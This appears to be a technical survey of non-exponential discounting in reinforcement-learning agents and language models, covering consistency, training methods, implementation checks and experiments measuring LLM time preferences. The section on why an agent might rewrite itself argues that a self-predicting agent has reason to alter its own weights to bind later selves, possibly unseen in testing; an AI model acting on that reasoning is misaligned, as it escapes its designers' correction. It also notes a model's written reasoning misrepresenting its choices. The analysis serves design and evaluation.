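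A trader can exploit an agent this way only if the trader knows the agent's discount curve and the agent has to consider every offer. These two conditions rarely occur together in ordinary life, which may be why people with inconsistent preferences don't lose all their money. A program that trades automatically is easier to exploit, because a trader can send it many small offers and work out its discount curve from the replies.

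### Why an agent might rewrite itself

An agent that can change its own code can bind its later selves without a contract. In the first example, the first self could replace its later weights of 3 and 1 with 1 and 2. The second self would then choose to wait, and the first self would get 9 instead of 8. In general, the agent gains the value of precommitment minus the value of the equilibrium, both measured by its present weights. It has reason to make the change whenever this gain is greater than the reward it would lose by making the change.

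The result need not be an exponential discounter. In the LessWrong post *a hypothesis concerning discounting*, abramdemski argues that a hyperbolic agent able to modify itself perfectly would fix its curve to a specific point in time, becoming the date-based hyperbolic agent described earlier. abramdemski also hypothesizes that people have imperfect mechanisms of this kind, and that the discomfort of contradicting themselves, or even the tendency to continue a project because of what they have already put into it, helps them keep to earlier plans.

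This argument seems to conflict with a well-known result. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) concludes that the ability to self-modify is harmless exactly when an agent predicts the effects of a modification and judges them by its current utility function. Such an agent has no reason to change its goals, because a later self with other goals would serve the current ones less well. But that paper's agents discount exponentially, so their later selves already want what the present self wants. If an agent instead restarts hyperbolic discounting at every step, its later self will have different preferences unless the agent intervenes, so the same reasoning about protecting its current goals gives it a reason to rewrite itself.

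The naive agent has no reason to rewrite itself, since it assumes that its later selves will carry out its plan. An agent has one only once it can predict its own behaviour, so improving its self-knowledge could cause a change that nobody saw in testing.

The agent's commitment depends on when it becomes able to fix its curve. In the example with 100 or 110 dollars, an agent that fixes its curve more than nine days before the first payment commits itself to waiting for the 110, while one that does so five days before commits itself to taking the 100. The argument gives each self a reason to impose its own weights but does not show that any self's weights are right. An agent that copied its preferences from a person would hold that person to whatever they wanted on the day it fixed its curve.

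If an agent restricts its later choices, for example by locking away its money, its later self still wants the money and may look for a way to open the lock. If the agent rewrites its weights instead, its later self doesn't want to undo the change and can still respond to news, because it is free to choose any action. An agent that is unsure of its present preferences could bind itself for a limited period, as in N-step commitment, and accept some loss at each reset.

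A designer who wants an agent to leave its own code alone should therefore avoid giving it a discount curve that restarts at every step. If the same curve runs from a fixed date, the agent starts with the weights it would have chosen for itself, and the designer chooses the date instead of the agent.

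## Training agents with non-exponential discounting

A designer who knows the rules of an environment can give an agent a hyperbolic objective by adding the date to its state and planning backwards. This is harder when the agent learns by trial and error, because standard methods such as Q-learning rely on a constant discount factor $\gamma$, which a hyperbolic curve doesn't have. An early method for deep learning agents avoided this problem but made the agents inconsistent, and later work corrected the inconsistency.

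### Learning many discount factors at once

A hyperbolic curve is an average of exponential ones, and a value is a weighted sum of rewards, so averaging works for values too. For a fixed policy, the hyperbolic value of an action is the average of its exponential values over all the discount factors $\gamma^k$, with $\gamma$ spread evenly between 0 and 1. Fedus and colleagues approximate this average in four steps:

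1. Choose a limited set of discount factors, spaced more closely near 1. Keep the largest below 1, where training becomes unstable.
2. Give the neural network a separate output, called a head, for each factor. The heads share the earlier layers, so each one adds little computation.
3. Train every head by Q-learning with its own factor.
4. To act, multiply each head's value by the width of the interval that its factor represents, add up the results, and take the action with the highest total.

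In the gym example with $k = 1$, a head with factor $\gamma$ assigns exercising a value of $-16 + 30\gamma$. This value rises from −16 to 14 as $\gamma$ goes from 0 to 1, and its average over that range is −1, the same as the hyperbolic value −16 + 30/2. Other weights on the heads produce other discount curves.

Fedus and colleagues first tested the method in Pathworld, where an agent chooses one path and follows it to the end. Path $i$ is $i^2$ steps long and gives a reward of $i$, so path 3 takes nine steps and gives a reward of 3. The agent also risks dying at every step. This risk is hidden from the agent and is drawn for each episode from a distribution with a mean rate of 0.05. The hyperbolic agent estimated the values of the paths with a mean squared error of 0.002, against 0.566 for the most accurate exponential agent. This advantage depended on assuming the right distribution of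 risks. When the risk came from a uniform distribution with the same mean, the hyperbolic agent's error was 0.235, against 0.266 for the exponential agent.

Pathworld cannot be used to tell whether an agent is inconsistent, because the agent makes only one decision and has no later chance to abandon its plan.

They then added the method to Rainbow, a strong agent for Atari video games, and it improved scores in 14 of 19 games. But a control agent that learned all the heads and acted on a single exponential value did about as well. Fedus and colleagues concluded that the gain came from learning to predict returns over several horizons, which appears to improve the layers that the heads share, whichever head chooses the actions. The extra heads worked badly with prioritised replay, a technique that makes an agent relearn more often from experiences it predicted poorly.

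### Where the curve restarts

The heads don't take the time step as input, and their weights are fixed. The agent therefore restarts the discount curve at every step, so it fails Lattimore and Hutter's consistency test.

In the gym example, such an agent buys a membership and then goes home. This plan only loses the joining fee, so it is not the best plan under any fixed list of positive weights. The agent's two choices therefore do not maximise any single objective of this kind, even though each looks best when the agent makes it.

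A second problem is that the averaging is valid only if all the heads estimate the value of the *same* policy. Standard Q-learning trains each head as if the agent will continue in the way that is best for that head's own factor. In the Member state, the values from heads with a factor above 0.53 are based on the agent exercising, and the values from the others on it going home. The average over all factors then puts the value of buying at 1.76, although the best plan is worth only 1. If the joining fee were 2.5, the agent would still buy, although no plan would justify the purchase.

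A designer can fix this second problem by training every head on the actions the agent will actually take. With fixed weights, this turns naive replanning into an equilibrium policy. The heads learn that a member will go home, so the agent never joins. To get the agent to the gym, the designer must also make the weights change with the date.

| How the heads learn and combine | Estimated value of buying | What the agent does | Return by the first weights |
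|---|---|---|---|
| Each head assumes its own best continuation, fixed weights | 1.76 | Buys, then goes home | −1 |
| All heads value the agent's real policy, fixed weights | −1 | Goes home at once | 0 |
| All heads value the agent's real policy, weights shift with the date | 1 | Buys and exercises | 1 |

The usual justification for hyperbolic discounting also requires the agent to track elapsed time. *Hyperbolically Discounted Advantage Estimation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* points out that episode length varies a great deal even under a well-trained policy, and treats this as a sign that the risk of the episode ending is uncertain. But if uncertain risk is the reason to discount hyperbolically, the agent must lower its estimate of that risk as it survives, and a mixture of exponential discount functions with fixed weights cannot do this.

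### Making the value depend on the date

Schultheis and colleagues put the date into the value function. They work in continuous time, but the idea is simpler in steps. Let $S(t)$ be the discount weight at date $t$, or equivalently the chance of surviving until then. The Bellman equation becomes

$$V(s,t) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \frac{S(t+1)}{S(t)} \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s', t+1) \Big]$$

The chance of surviving one more step, given that the agent has survived so far, replaces the constant $\gamma$. With $S(t) = 1/(1+t)$, it is 1/2 at the first step, then 2/3, then 3/4. At date 1, an agent with a gym membership values exercising at −16 + (2/3) × 30 = 4, so it exercises. At date 0, buying the membership is worth −1 + (1/2) × 4 = 1, which equals the value of the whole plan.

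Schultheis and colleagues solve the continuous version by training a neural network that takes the state and time as inputs. They sample random states and times, measure how far the network's values are from satisfying the equation, and adjust the network to reduce the error. The method requires a model of the environment and a finite set of actions.

The method was tested on two simulated problems. In one, an agent with a regular income can spend it for immediate reward or invest it for later interest. The agent spends at first and invests later, when its estimate of the risk has fallen. In the other, an agent on a line first moves towards a small nearby reward, but later it becomes worthwhile to travel to a larger, more distant one.

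Schultheis and colleagues call these switches preference reversals, but the agent has not abandoned a plan, because it could have announced at the start when it would switch. They use the term differently when they criticize Fedus and colleagues, whose agent cannot act differently in the same state on different dates. That agent can still break its own plans, as it does in the gym.

### Learning with shifting weights

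Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, combine date-dependent values with deep learning that needs no model of the environment. They write $d_t$ for the discount weight at date $t$ and $\hat d_t = d_{t+1}/d_t$ for the one-step factor. The value of an action at date $t$ is then

$$Q_t(s,a) = R(s,a) + \hat d_t\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'} Q_{t+1}(s', a')\Big]$$

Each reward's discount weight depends on the time since the episode began, so the agent keeps to the plan that was best at the start, as it would under precommitment.

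They offer two ways to train such an agent. The direct way is to give the network the date as an input and use $\hat d_t$ in place of $\gamma$ whenever it updates an estimate. The other way keeps the many heads but changes their weights. If head $i$ has discount factor $\gamma_i$ and starts with weight $w_i$, its weight at date $t$ is

$$w_{i,t} = \frac{w_i\, \gamma_i^t}{\sum_j w_j\, \gamma_j^t}$$

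This is the rule that lets a group with different discount factors keep its plans. Weight moves from impatient heads to patient ones, here for three heads that start equal:

| Date | Weight on $\gamma = 0.5$ | Weight on $\gamma = 0.9$ | Weight on $\gamma = 0.99$ | One-step factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.797 |
| 5 | 2% | 38% | 60% | 0.946 |
| 20 | 0% | 13% | 87% | 0.978 |
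| 50 | 0% | 1% | 99% | 0.989 |

In the algorithm, the agent chooses the next action using the mixture for the next date, and every head learns from that action. All the heads therefore estimate the value of the same policy, which the averaging requires. With ten heads, training took less than 5 per cent longer than with one.

Other ways of changing the weights do not give the same guarantee. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a small network that sets the weights according to the state. An agent that returns to an earlier state gets the same weights as before, whereas the rule above would have shifted more weight to the patient heads. The method may help an agent learn, but it does not in general make the agent follow one objective.

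### Tracking the reward so far

An agent that maximises a risk measure of the whole return also needs a record of the reward so far. Moghimi and colleagues use the stock of Ávila Pires and colleagues and replace the constant $\gamma$ with the one-step factor:

$$C_{t+1} = \frac{C_t + R_{t+1}}{\hat d_t}$$

Suppose the agent starts 10 short of a threshold, so $C_0 = -10$, and the weights are $1/(1+t)$. A first reward of 1 leaves it 9 short, measured with the date-0 weight. Rewards at date 1 count half as much, so the agent needs 18 at that date, and the stock is (−10 + 1)/(1/2) = −18. If it then receives 3, the stock becomes (−18 + 3)/(2/3) = −22.5.

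Writing $G_t$ for the discounted return from date $t$ onward, the total outcome satisfies

$$C_0 + G_0 = d_t\,(C_t + G_t)$$

The agent can therefore judge any later choice by its effect on the outcome as seen from the start. Knowing $d_t$ also lets it use measures that depend on the scale of the rewards, such as the entropic measure. Its network predicts the distribution of later returns for each action, and the agent computes the measure from this distribution, the stock and the date.

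Moghimi and colleagues prove that backward planning on this larger state finds the best policy when the last step is known. The proof requires a form of the independence axiom.

### Why an endless task needs a cap

In a task without a last step, repeated updates are guaranteed to shrink the errors at a steady rate only if the one-step discount factor stays below some fixed number less than 1. Hyperbolic weights don't meet this condition because their factor approaches 1 over time. With $k = 0.05$, it is 0.952 at date 0, 0.992 at date 100 and 0.999 at date 1,000.

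Raising the denominator to a power above 1 keeps the values finite, but the one-step factor still approaches 1. Moghimi and colleagues therefore cap the factor:

$$\hat d_t^{\text{ new}} = \min(\hat d_t,\ \gamma_{\text{tail}})$$

With $k = 0.05$ and a cap of 0.99, the curve is hyperbolic up to date 79 and exponential afterwards. The agent remains consistent, because each date's weight is still fixed from the start. But the cap changes the objective. A reward at date 500 has a weight of 0.003, compared with 0.038 on the original curve. A designer who chose hyperbolic discounting to give the distant future more weight should check how much of that weight the cap removes.

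Another option is to leave the highest discount factors out of the average, which gives weights of $\gamma_{\text{tail}}^t/(1+kt)$. A mixture with a finite number of heads needs no separate cap, because its one-step factor approaches the largest $\gamma_i$.

For the full problem, Moghimi and colleagues adopt Hau and colleagues' idea of ignoring risk after a chosen date, here $T'$. They use a constant factor from then on, and plan backwards from $T'$ with the intended discount curve and risk measure. For the entropic measure, the loss from ignoring risk after $T'$ is at most

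$$\frac{\beta\, \Delta_R^2\, D_{T'}^2}{8}$$

where $\Delta_R$ is the range of possible rewards and $D_{T'}$ is the total discount weight from $T'$ onward. With the capped curve above, $\beta = 0.01$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is about 0.5 for $T' = 79$ and about 0.0001 for $T' = 500$.

This proof does not cover CVaR. Moghimi and colleagues recommend combining CVaR with a small weight on the average return, so that the agent still has a reason to earn more once it is sure to pass its threshold.

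### Time preference and risk preference together

Moghimi and colleagues give a small grid example in which three risk attitudes and two discount functions lead to six different best plans. A simpler case with four plans shows why a designer has to choose both a risk attitude and a discount function. The exponential curve below has $\gamma = 0.9$ and the hyperbolic curve has $k = 0.1$. Both gambles have even odds.

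| Plan | Average, exponential | Average, hyperbolic | Worst half, exponential | Worst half, hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 after 1 step | 3.60 | 3.64 | **3.60** | 3.64 |
| 0 or 10 after 1 step | **4.50** | 4.55 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 after 20 steps | 1.82 | 5.00 | 1.82 | **5.00** |
| 0 or 36 after 20 steps | 2.19 | **6.00** | 0 | 0 |

Each column has a different winner. The discount function decides whether the agent waits, and the risk measure decides whether it gambles.

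In the same grid, the mixture found the best plan in one of the three hyperbolic cases with three heads, in two with six, and in all three with ten.

A larger test concerns an investor who starts with 100. The investor can buy an early goal for 100 halfway through the period or a late goal for 150 at the end, and chooses among 15 portfolios along the way. The late goal is worth twice as much as the early one. These are the results for agents that maximise the average over 30 steps:

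| Discounting | Reaches the early goal | Reaches the late goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.8% | 73.7% |
| Exponential, $\gamma = 0.99$ | 27.5% | 69.8% |
| Hyperbolic, $k = 0.05$ | 43.8% | 58.7% |

The hyperbolic agent's shift towards the early goal shows only that this hyperbolic curve discounts more steeply between steps 15 and 30 than an exponential curve with $\gamma = 0.99$. Moghimi and colleagues interpret the shift as a preference reversal that exponential discounting cannot capture, but an exponential agent with $\gamma$ of about 0.9765 would rank every plan in the same way. Rewards arrive only at steps 15 and 30, so the ranking depends only on the ratio of the weights at those steps, which is 0.7 for both agents.

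Agents that maximised the average of the worst tenth of returns chose the early goal in more than 80 per cent of runs, with or without discounting. Because these agents were averse to risk, the discount function had little effect on their choices.

### The Atari comparison

Moghimi and colleagues then tested whether shifting weights help in a harder setting, training agents on 50 Atari games for 40 million frames with three random seeds per game. All the multi-head agents had ten heads. The date-aware hyperbolic agent scored higher than a version with fixed weights in 39 games, with a mean gain of 39.89 per cent and a median gain of 18.14 per cent.

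The appendix adds three comparisons. In one, the fixed-weight agent also receives the date as an input. In the other two, the agents act on exponential values and do not receive the date.

| Compared with | Sees the date | Games in which shifting weights did better | Mean gain | Median gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed hyperbolic weights | no | 39 of 50 | 39.89% | 18.14% |
| Fixed hyperbolic weights | yes | 33 of 50 | 15.73% | 8.02% |
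| One exponential head, $\gamma = 0.99$ | no | 40 of 50 | not reported | 51.3% |
| Ten heads, acting on the largest $\gamma$ | no | 36 of 50 | not reported | 17.0% |

The gains are much smaller when the fixed-weight agent can see the date, so much of the original advantage probably came from seeing the date. Unlike some Atari tests, these games did not repeat actions at random, so a step count may help an agent recognise where it is in a familiar sequence. Some advantage remains. If the two agents were equally good, one of them would win at least 33 of 50 games about one time in thirty.

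Moghimi and colleagues attribute the remaining gain to the consistent objective, but it could also come from how they approximated the hyperbolic curve. Their formula sets the smallest of the ten discount factors to 0 and gives the head with that factor about a third of the total weight. With fixed weights, a reward one step away counts for only 65 per cent of an immediate one at every step, compared with 95 per cent on the true curve with $k = 0.05$. Shifting weights remove this error after the first step, because the head with a factor of 0 has no weight from then on. The fixed-weight agents were therefore much more short-sighted than an exact hyperbolic agent that restarts its curve. A test with more heads, or without the zero factor, would separate the two causes.

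The results also do not show that hyperbolic discounting beats exponential discounting. The comparison has no exponential agent that sees the date, and seeing the date clearly helped the fixed-weight agent. Learning several horizons also helped. The ten-head exponential agent beat the one-head agent in 30 games, with a median gain of 9.6 per cent.

The scores add up clipped rewards and don't measure consistency. Clipping limits the size of each reward during training, so a large success may count no more than a small one. Nobody measured how often the agents departed from their plans, or what return they earned under the hyperbolic weights. A game with a baseline score near zero can also distort the mean gain by producing an enormous percentage. Moghimi and colleagues give this as their reason for reporting only medians in the exponential comparisons.

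A designer who wants an equilibrium policy needs a different measure of success. *Beyond the Bellman Recursion* (2026) trains agents on a classic problem in which an investor decides how much to consume and how much to put into risky assets. With hyperbolic discounting, it scores each agent by how far its policy is from the equilibrium policy, so an agent that followed its first plan perfectly could score badly.

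### Checking an implementation

These checks are for an agent that should keep to one hyperbolic objective counted from the start of the episode.

1. **Is the date in the state?** The network needs the number of steps since the start as an input. If the agent learns from stored experiences, each record needs the date of both the state and the next state. The second fixed-weight agent in the Atari test shows that this is not sufficient, since it had the date but still restarted its curve.

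2. **Does the training target restart?** The update should multiply the next value by $d_{t+1}/d_t$ for the date of the experience. Code that always uses $d_1/d_0$ restarts the curve. In a mixture, the weights must shift with the date, and all heads must learn from the same next action. The gym makes a quick test with weights of $1/(1+t)$: exercising at date 1 should be worth 4, and buying at date 0 should be worth 1. A value of −1 for exercising means that the curve restarts. A value near 1.76 for buying means that each head is assuming its own best continuation. The designer should also add up the heads' weights at each delay and compare the result with the intended curve, which would expose an error like the zero factor.

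3. **Does the plan change when nothing was learned?** Stop training, use an environment without chance, record the plan at the first step, and compare it with what the agent does. If the agent does not produce an explicit plan, compare the return it predicts at the start with the return it gets, using the first weights for both. The agent in the first row of the gym table predicts 1.76 and gets −1.

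The third check needs a choice that a restart would change. Lamont and colleagues compared plans with actions in a planning agent and found that its hyperbolic version was consistent at every value of $k$ they measured except 1.8, where the agent always planned to start working towards a larger, delayed reward at the next step and never started. With weights of $1/(1+t)$, one suitable choice is between 100 at step 30 and a fixed amount at step 31 that is more than about 103.3 and less than 200. An agent that restarts its discount curve will plan to wait for the larger amount but take the 100 at step 30.

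The designer should run the same check with exponential discounting. If the plan still changes, the cause is poor search or inaccurate value estimates, and changing the discount function will not fix it.

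## Measuring the time preferences of trained models

Researchers have to infer a language model's discount function from its choices because they can't observe it directly. They usually ask the model to choose between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later, as psychologists do with people. These questions can test three different properties, only one of which is whether the model keeps its plans.

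### Three questions about the same payments

Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, defines the three properties. Applied to the choice between 100 and 110 dollars, they compare the answers to these questions:

- Question A, on day 0: 100 dollars today or 110 tomorrow?
- Question B, on day 0: 100 dollars in 30 days or 110 in 31 days?
- Question C, on day 30: 100 dollars today or 110 tomorrow?

Preferences are stationary if A and B always get the same answer, whatever the sums and delays. They are time-invariant if A and C do, and dynamically consistent if B and C do. Any two of these properties imply the third, because if A matches both B and C, then B matches C. Four agents from earlier sections show how the properties come apart:

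| Agent | A | B | C | Property that holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, $\gamma = 0.95$ | 110 | 110 | 110 | All three |
| Hyperbolic, curve restarts each day | 100 | 110 | 100 | Time invariance only |
| Hyperbolic, curve runs from day 0 | 100 | 110 | 110 | Consistency only |
| Exponential, but $\gamma$ falls from 0.95 to 0.75 | 110 | 110 | 100 | Stationarity only |

A hyperbolic discount curve measured at a single time doesn't prove that an agent is dynamically inconsistent, as the example of the agent with the uncertain risk showed. An exponential curve doesn't rule out inconsistency either, since the last agent in the table has an exponential curve on day 0 and still breaks its plan.

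Halevy put all three questions to students at the University of British Columbia, who were already coming to a weekly tutorial. They chose between 100 dollars and sums from 99 to 110 dollars a week later, first with the earlier payment due at once and then with it due in four weeks. Four weeks later they chose again, without seeing their earlier answers. Halevy compared the sums at which each of 117 students switched to the later payment:

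| Properties that held exactly | Students |
|---|---|
| All three | 41 |
| Stationarity only | 25 |
| Consistency only | 15 |
| Time invariance only | 12 |
| None | 24 |

Of the 66 students whose preferences were stationary in the first sitting, 25 ranked the payments differently four weeks later. Of the 51 whose preferences were not stationary, 15 kept the same ranking. Only three students fitted the textbook account, in which a person is more impatient about immediate payments than later ones and is just as impatient when asked again. Ignoring differences of a dollar raises the share of consistent students from 48 to 60 per cent. Halevy suspects that some of the others had unexpectedly run short of cash, which would mean they were responding to new information.

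Unlike a student, a language model usually has fixed parameters after training. If question C is a bare prompt with the same wording as question A, the model will give the same answers with the same probabilities. Time invariance then holds automatically, and different answers to A and B do predict a broken plan. But an agent partway through a task also sees the date, its own notes and a record of what has happened, and any of these can change its answer. A reversal in one sitting is a good reason to suspect that the agent will break its plans, but testing this requires asking question C in the setting where the agent will work.

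### Guessing rewards from behaviour

In these tests the experimenter knows the amounts on offer. An observer who only watches an agent act has to infer both the rewards and the discount function, and a mistake about the rewards can make a wrong discount function fit the agent's behavior.

Skalse and Abate study how much an observer can learn in this situation. The field that works backwards from behaviour to rewards is called inverse reinforcement learning. They assume a slightly random agent that chooses better actions more often, so that unlimited data reveals exactly how much better one action is than another in each state. That is still not enough to identify the rewards. In the gym, for example, two very different sets of rewards fit the same behaviour:

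| Action | Rewards, first explanation | Rewards, second explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Buy a membership | −1 | 1 |
| Exercise | −16 | −1 |
| Enjoy the benefits | 30 | 0 |
| Go home | 0 | 0 |

Two explanations predict the same behavior from an agent that replans naively with weights of 1/(1 + delay). The first is that it wants to be fit but gives in to temptation, and the second is that it likes having a gym membership but gets nothing out of exercise. Under both, buying a membership is worth 1 to the agent, exercising is worth −1 and going home is worth 0, so it usually buys a membership and goes home, with exceptions equally often. An assistant that planned on its behalf with $\gamma = 0.9$ would send it to the gym under the first explanation and leave it at home under the second.

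Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is general. Suppose the observed agent uses one discount function and the observer wants to plan with another. If the two functions discount a one-step delay differently, then in nearly every environment where runs end, for any set of rewards, another set fits the behaviour equally well but leads to a different policy under the observer's function. If the functions discount one step equally but differ on longer delays, this still happens in some environments. The theorems cover naive, precommitted and equilibrium agents, and apply even when both functions are exponential.

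Changing the environment may distinguish the two explanations, which more observations of the same kind cannot do. If the benefits of exercise arrived at the same time as the effort, exercising would be worth 14 under the first explanation and −1 under the second. A tester who cannot observe the rewards should therefore vary the delays.

### When the shape of the curve matters

How much an error about the discount function matters depends on what the observer uses the function for. *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions* (Moore, Nofshin et al., 2025) considers a health app that can remind people of a distant goal. A reminder makes a person more patient for one step. The app needs to predict when someone would otherwise settle for a nearby distraction.

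If the person discounts hyperbolically at rate $k$, Moore and colleagues recommend modelling them as an exponential discounter with

$$\gamma = \frac{1}{1+k}$$

This is the proportion of value that the hyperbolic curve keeps over its first and steepest step. The exponential model loses the same proportion at every step, so it never overestimates how much the person values a more distant goal. Suppose $k = 1$, the goal is worth 1 in two steps, and a distraction is available now. The person values the goal at 1/3, but the model's estimate is 1/4. If the distraction is worth 0.4, the person would choose it, as the model predicts, and the app sends a reminder. If it is worth 0.3, the person would hold out, but the model predicts that they won't, so the app sends an unnecessary reminder. Moore and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting with known rules, the app always sends a reminder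 when one is needed.

They then simulated people who discount hyperbolically in 1,000 small random environments whose rules the app had to learn. The exponential model earned more reward than a hyperbolic model, even though the hyperbolic model described the people correctly. The hyperbolic model predicted people's values more accurately, but its mistakes more often caused the app to withhold a needed reminder. When the researchers supplied the true rules, the hyperbolic model did as well as possible.

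This is good evidence that a cautious approximation can be enough for deciding when to step in. It does not cover broken plans, because Moore and colleagues left preference reversals out of their model of people. It also does not show that the approximation is safe for inferring what people want. The factor $1/(1+k)$ matches the hyperbolic curve over one step, so the broader of Skalse and Abate's two theorems does not apply to it, but the other does.

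### Money now or money later

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked language models to choose between $1,000 now and a sum from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, the researchers fitted a smooth curve to the choices and read off the indifference point, the delayed sum that the model valued as much as $1,000 now. An indifference point of $2,000 gives a discount weight of one half at that delay.

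For GPT-4o, a 2024 model, a hyperbolic curve fitted these weights closely and an exponential curve fitted them poorly. Across models, the hyperbolic fit improved with size and the exponential fit got worse. Mazeika and colleagues excluded models without a consistent curve from the main analysis, so the trend describes only models that had one.

The shape of the discount curve isn't enough to support their conclusion that the larger models place considerable weight on the future. A hyperbolic discounter with $k = 1$ per month gives a payment in 60 months a weight of 1.6 per cent, while an exponential discounter with $\gamma = 0.99$ per month gives it 55 per cent.

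The hyperbolic fit could also reflect how a model calculates a fair price for waiting. At 1 per cent interest a month, 1,000 dollars grows to 1,600 in 60 months with simple interest and to 1,817 with compound interest. A model that asked for simple interest would have hyperbolic weights of $1/(1 + 0.01n)$ after $n$ months, and one that asked for compound interest would have exponential weights.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, varied the delay $d$ and the premium $r$, the percentage by which the later payment exceeds the earlier one. They fitted the probability of choosing the later payment with

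$$P_{\text{later}} = \sigma(b_0 + b_d\, d + b_p\, r)$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. In an impatient agent that likes money, $b_d$ is negative and $b_p$ is positive, so it needs a larger premium to accept a longer delay. For the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, an open model, the fitted surface sloped the wrong way: the model needed a *smaller* premium for a longer delay. The 8-billion-parameter version behaved as expected, though it discounted only weakly over short periods. Most of the models that Tak and colleagues tested had irregular surfaces.

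Under both hyperbolic and exponential discounting, a longer delay calls for more compensation, so it makes little sense to ask which of the two fits a surface that slopes the other way. The two studies therefore disagree partly about which models to count, since Mazeika and colleagues excluded models with erratic answers, while Tak and colleagues reported them as a finding. Model size probably explains some of the remaining disagreement, because both studies found more orderly answers in larger models.

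### A patient score and an impatient model

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave two Qwen3 models the Kirby questionnaire, a standard set of 27 choices between a small sum today and a larger one later. The models' answers implied a hyperbolic discount rate $k$ below 0.005 per day, compared with about 0.013 for people. A payment loses half its value at a delay of 77 days if $k$ is 0.013, and at 200 days if $k$ is 0.005.

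By this measure the models are several times more patient than people. But for each question, the researchers also searched for the delayed sum at which the model would switch, up to 20 times the immediate sum. The 8-billion-parameter model had a switching point in only 8 of the 27 questions when it answered directly, and in 12 when it reasoned in writing first. With written reasoning, the smaller model took 31 dollars today over 620 dollars in a week. A hyperbolic discounter would do that only if $k$ were above 2.7 per day, more than 500 times the upper limit from the questionnaire.

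In one case, the smaller model, answering in the role of a heroin user, chose $47 today over $924 in 160 days, but chose the later sum when it was raised to $925. It wrote almost the same reasoning both times, in favor of taking the money today. A model's written reasoning is thus not a reliable way to find out why it made a choice. The same role made the larger model so patient that it waited 117 days for a sum no larger than the one it could have had immediately.

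A single value of $k$ does not show any of this, because the scoring method assumes that a discount curve exists and returns the one that best fits the 27 answers, even if the fit is poor.

### Order, wording and deadlines

The order in which a prompt lists the options can matter more than the delay. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered 30 models a choice between 20,000 dollars in six months and a larger sum in ten years. They combined ten time horizons, three sizes of the larger sum, eight descriptions of the situation, two orders and two ways of labelling the options, which makes 960 prompts per model. These are some of the results when the prompt mentioned no deadline:

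| Model | Chose ten years when listed second | Chose ten years when listed first | Both orders together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 23% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94% | 17% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 83% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96% | 92% | 94% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 92% | 100% | 96% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually picked whichever payment was presented second, which is why it seems almost indifferent between the two in the last column. The other three models in the lower rows do prefer the larger sum. GPT-5.4 also responded to its size, choosing it 62.5 per cent of the time at 100,000 dollars (a return of about 18 per cent a year) and always at 300,000 dollars (about 33 per cent a year).

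Mazeika and colleagues also asked questions in both orders, but they combined the answers into one probability. This is harmless if order only affects the answer when the options are nearly tied, because it then blurs the indifference point without moving it much. But if order decides the answer across a wide range of sums, the combined probability can make a model that chooses by position look like one that weighs the options.

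Some prompts set a deadline by which the money had to be useful. When the deadline was one, two or five years, only the six-month payment arrived in time. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always chose it. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 chose it half the time, and swapping the order of the options changed its answer in at least 94 per cent of cases. An older version of the same model chose correctly only 24 per cent of the time.

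The Claude models switch abruptly from the short-term to the long-term option when the deadline reaches ten years. Correct reasoning would produce this switch, since the larger payment arrives in exactly ten years, but Rios-Sialer and colleagues see it as a possible sign that the models use a shortcut. Better evidence for a shortcut is that the smaller Claude models choose based on the order of the options when the deadline is 20 to 50 years away. The deadline test measures whether a model can rule out a payment that comes too late, so a model could pass it and still have inconsistent preferences between payments that arrive in time.

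Prompts can also change the preference itself. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring how far a model's choices move between a prompt that emphasises the future and one that emphasises the present. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, chose later payments when the prompt emphasised the future. They only partly adjusted their choices to the identity or location of the person they were choosing for.

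An assistant should adapt to the patience of the person it serves, so a large shift in its discount rate between prompts is not necessarily a fault. But it does mean that any measured rate applies only to the model with the prompt used in the test. An agent whose instructions change halfway through a task may change its plan for that reason alone.

### Changing the preference from inside

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also looked for the part of a model that handles these choices, using Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which has 36 layers. In one method, they copied the internal activity from one prompt into the model's run on another and checked whether the choice changed. Several methods pointed to layers 17 to 35, and all but one singled out the same component in layer 24.

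They then changed the model's preference by steering, which adds a fixed pattern of numbers to a layer's activity while the model runs. The pattern came from the difference between short-term and long-term answers. At layer 22, the strongest setting in their main comparison multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4. Reversing the pattern pushed the model towards short-term answers, and a slightly stronger setting made its writing worse.

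The researchers could read the preference best at layer 26, but steering worked best at layers 19 to 22. The layer where a monitor detects short-term thinking may therefore be the wrong place to correct it. The same region also carries unrelated information, such as how reliable the model's reasoning has been so far, so steering there might have side effects.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues call the evidence suggestive, and they steered only one small model. A more patient model is also not necessarily more consistent. Steering that raised patience equally at every step might leave a preference reversal in place, and turning steering on partway through a task could cause one.

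### From stated choices to plans

Choices between sums of money are an odd way to measure patience, even in people, because anyone who can borrow and lend freely does best to pick the payment worth more at the market interest rate and arrange their spending separately. Halevy notes that some researchers want experiments to use only rewards that people consume directly. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, whom Halevy cites, found that people were inconsistent about when to do unpleasant work but consistent about money. Halevy attributes the difference to the study's design, in which people made their first decisions about work in a laboratory and their later ones online. If the difference is real, it matters for agents because their plans are mostly about when to do work.

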